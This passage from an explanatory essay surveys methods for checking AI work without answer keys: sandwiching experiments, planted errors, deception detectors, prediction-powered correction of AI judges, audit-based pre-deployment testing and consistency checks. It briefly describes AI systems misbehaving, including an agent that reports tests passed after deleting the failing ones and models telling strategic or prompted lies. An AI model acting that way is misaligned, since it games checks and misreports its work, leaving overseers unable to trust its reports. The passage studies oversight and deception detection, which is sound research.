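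Deferral isn't morally neutral either, because the assistant still has to respond to users while the developer waits, and its default responses favor some values over others. Someone who thinks factory farming is a moral catastrophe won't see an assistant that helps plan a new poultry shed as neutral. A developer who prefers to wait has to judge that keeping options open matters more than what happens to people and animals in the meantime.

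Leaving the decision to the user is often right, because they know their parent and will live with the result. But it also gives priority to the user's judgment, and the parent, who may have the most to lose, is not part of the conversation. If the job offer expires on Friday, an assistant that recommends taking more time is in effect advising the user to turn the offer down.

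## Testing a substitute without an answer key

A developer who can't wait for better judgment has to use one of the substitutes, but measuring how well it works requires the labels that are missing. The experiments on debate and weak-to-strong training therefore used questions with known answers. Whether their results hold for an 80-page contract depends on how closely the test questions resemble it, and researchers have several designs for making the two more alike.

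### Non-experts between a model and experts

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the result at the end. For example, people without legal training might use the careers assistant to review long contracts, and employment lawyers would then check the reviews.

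*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified version with answer keys instead of experts. Participants chatted with an AI assistant while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group had questions from specialist exams, and the other had questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes for each.

| | Specialist exams | Long stories |
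|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but they were overconfident. When their combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions.

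Participants saw the correct answer after each question. Real overseers would have to decide without those answers when their method had become reliable, which Bowman and colleagues regard as one of the main difficulties. The researchers also excluded two of the ten participants because they had done better alone than the model, and sandwiching requires people who know less than the model.

Leike points out that sandwiching stops working once developers can't find anyone who knows more than the model. It may also miss some problems with values. One commenter on Cotra's post observed that people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice, so success there wouldn't show how to handle questions where people disagree about the standard.

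### Answering what you know and trusting the model for the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from that experiment. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this.

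A rough calculation makes it plausible, though. People who know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest would score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If they copied the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score

$$0.43+0.57\times0.57\approx0.75$$

which matches the actual result without anyone checking the model's work. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so some checking may have happened too. The same calculation gives 72% for the stories, less than the actual 77%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the length of a conversation and accuracy.

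If a model knows everything its overseer knows, this strategy adds nothing. The overseer accepts every answer, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two new experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions. Those who could only chat with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone (p = 0.003). Those who also read its arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

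In the second, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

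In both groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. For the problems GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The research still had some value, since people's confidence rose less when GPT-4's answer was wrong than when it was right.

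Recchia and colleagues caution that these results apply only to the simple methods they tested. The models are also old by now. Even so, these methods did no better than accepting whatever the model says, which is a baseline an oversight method should have to beat.

### Hidden answers, later results and planted errors

Researchers can also take a task with a known label and hide the label from the judges. In the critic experiment that Leike described, tests had already shown which programs were correct, but the judges could only read the code. The result may not carry over to large projects, because a task with ready-made tests usually has a clear specification. A critic that helps people find a bug in such a program might not help them notice that a large project solves the wrong problem.

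Bowkis and colleagues propose testing a model on research that scientists completed after its training data ends. For example, researchers could give an AI agent the notes and code from when a project was half finished, ask it to continue, and compare its conclusions with the real ones. Each new model has more recent training data, which leaves fewer completed projects to test it on. Researchers could test older models instead, but these are less capable than the ones they want to know about. Using completed projects also tends to leave out problems that people couldn't solve. The conclusions of completed projects can also be wrong, so a test based on physics from the 1870s would have penalized an agent for correctly doubting that the aether existed.

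Researchers can damage a piece of work on purpose even when nobody knows how good it is. Leike calls such changes "tampers". The damaged version is very probably worse than the original, so the pair has a label even though neither version has one alone. The developer of the careers assistant could delete a warning from the assistant's review of an 80-page contract and see whether human checkers notice.

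Suppose the checkers find 80 of 100 planted errors and 8 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, there were about 10 real errors, and about 2 remain. If the checkers find only 20% of real errors, there were about 40, and about 32 remain. The second case is a serious possibility, because Leike warns that natural-looking errors are hard to plant, and training on human approval removes the real errors that people notice most easily.

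Leike therefore favors training models to plant errors that are as subtle and severe as possible. Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team looks for them with AI assistance. This is a harder test, but it covers only the kinds of errors that the first team and its agent hide.

### Deception detectors

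Researchers can plant an error in a test more easily than they can plant an intention in an AI system. A deception detector is a method, such as a probe of a model's activations, for telling when an AI system is trying to mislead people. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test one. Their paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

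The careers assistant is strategically deceiving a user only if it makes a claim because of what the user will then believe. A false statement is not enough to establish this. If the assistant tells a user that a failing company is financially secure, it may have made a mistake, or training may have given it a habit of reassuring people.

Researchers often produce examples of deception by training or prompting a model to say false things. But a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be reacting to the name by reflex. A detector could miss this reflex and still catch strategic deception, or the reverse.

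A prompted lie may be role-play. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write prompts like those in this test set, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Like an actor who says something false on stage, Gemini may not have been deceiving anyone.

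A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about itself, a test that labels its claim to be Qwen as a lie is wrong.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could look for a plan to deceive in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such a plan is good evidence of deception, but this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest, so a detector that only recognised talk of deception would get a perfect score. Researchers could instead look for statements that the model knows to be false. They wouldn't have to prove intent, but they would still have to establish what the model believes.

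AI agents may provide better evidence because their actions can contradict what they say. An agent might report that a program passed every test after deleting the tests that failed. But it may have learned this habit because training rewarded it.

A detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. But a developer who might have to delay a release because of a detector's warning needs some evidence that it works on strategic deception.

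### Correcting an imperfect judge

When true labels are expensive but obtainable, developers can combine a few of them with many verdicts from an AI judge. The verdicts alone can be badly wrong. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that showing a judge mostly examples of acceptable answers raised a system's measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark. More verdicts from the same judge would not reveal this error. More comparisons between answers also would not show whether a judge scores long answers higher because they are better or because they are long. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that this is an identification problem and recommends using a few trusted labels to test any assumption about the judge's bias.

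Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general way to correct such errors. Let $f$ be the judge's verdict on a reply and $Y$ the true label, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. If the judge marks $N$ replies and experts check another $n$, the estimated share of good replies is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average verdict, and the second corrects it by the judge's average error on the replies that experts checked. The correction works whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes, as long as the experts check a random sample.

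Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 replies from the careers assistant. Experts check 400 more replies. In 12% of these the judge approved a bad reply, and in 2% it rejected a good one. The judge's approval rate is therefore 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 70%. Its standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the 400 expert labels alone. To match that precision without the judge, the developer would need just over 600 expert labels.

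With a million verdicts from the judge, the standard error would still be 1.8 points, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 expert labels. A bad judge reduces the need for expert labels even less. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original method can do worse than using the true labels alone, and offers a version that adapts to the quality of the judge's verdicts. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), uninformative verdicts don't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

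*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction that works for one model may not work for another, so the developer should have experts check new replies after retraining the assistant. The method also corrects only the average and doesn't show which of the judge's 8,000 approvals are wrong, so it is more useful for testing a model than for training one.

### How many true labels a judge can save

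*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to help decide when a developer has tested an AI agent enough. Testing continues until the procedure guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below a chosen limit.

The procedure was tested on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents. In 81.6% of them, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed with the reference label on whether the session had failed. With a limit of 10%, the procedure needed the following numbers of labels and sessions on average.

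| Method | True labels | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| True label for every session | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| Judge, with a random 10% of sessions audited | 896 | 8,943 |
| Judge, with extra audits when it was uncertain | 3,297 | 6,291 |

Random audits cut the number of true labels by about 70% but almost tripled the number of sessions. They are worth using if a true label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as another session. The third method needed more true labels than the method without a judge, though Li and colleagues expect tuning to improve both methods that use one.

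The developer can't stop auditing altogether. Li and colleagues require every real failure to have some chance of an audit, because otherwise the judge could keep missing the same kind of failure and nobody would find out. They also acknowledge that the guarantee ignores how much harm a failure causes. A catastrophe that happens once in a million sessions would fit within a 10% limit.

The "true" labels in this experiment came from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had found no specific failure in 255 of the 993 sessions that an earlier AI judge had scored as failures. The experiment is a fair test of the statistics, but the guarantee depends on the quality of the labels used in the audits.

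The developer could pay lawyers to audit a few hundred of the assistant's reviews of long contracts, and it could ask a random sample of users how satisfied they are after two years. But no audit can supply even one true label for how a particular user would have fared in the job they turned down, so the developer can't calculate the correction term in that case.

### Consistency checks

Some errors show up without true labels. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants sometimes asked the model about each of a question's four options separately, restarting the conversation in between. If the model called two options correct, at least one of its answers had to be wrong.

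The developer can use such contradictions to calculate a minimum error rate. Suppose it asks the assistant 1,000 yes-or-no questions about contracts, each in two wordings that mean the same thing, and gets opposite answers to 120 of them. One answer in each of these pairs must be wrong, so at least 6% of the 2,000 answers are wrong. The answers in the other 880 pairs could be all correct or all wrong, so the error rate could be as high as 94%.

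Consistency checks work even for the labels that are hardest to get. If a forecaster gives a user a 60% chance of being satisfied in a job and a 50% chance of not being satisfied, at least one forecast is wrong, even if the user never takes the job. If the careers assistant tells one user to stay near a sick parent and another to leave, and the two cases differ only in the users' names, most people would call that a mistake, whatever they think the user owes the parent.

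Passing the checks proves much less. An assistant that calls every company financially secure never contradicts itself. An assistant trained to avoid contradictions can pass by making both answers wrong. Smith and colleagues think that asking the same question in different ways is often enough to find out what a model believes, but they warn that this may fail if the model is keeping up a lie. The human simulator in the vault example could also pass, because someone fooled by the camera would consistently say that the diamond was safe.
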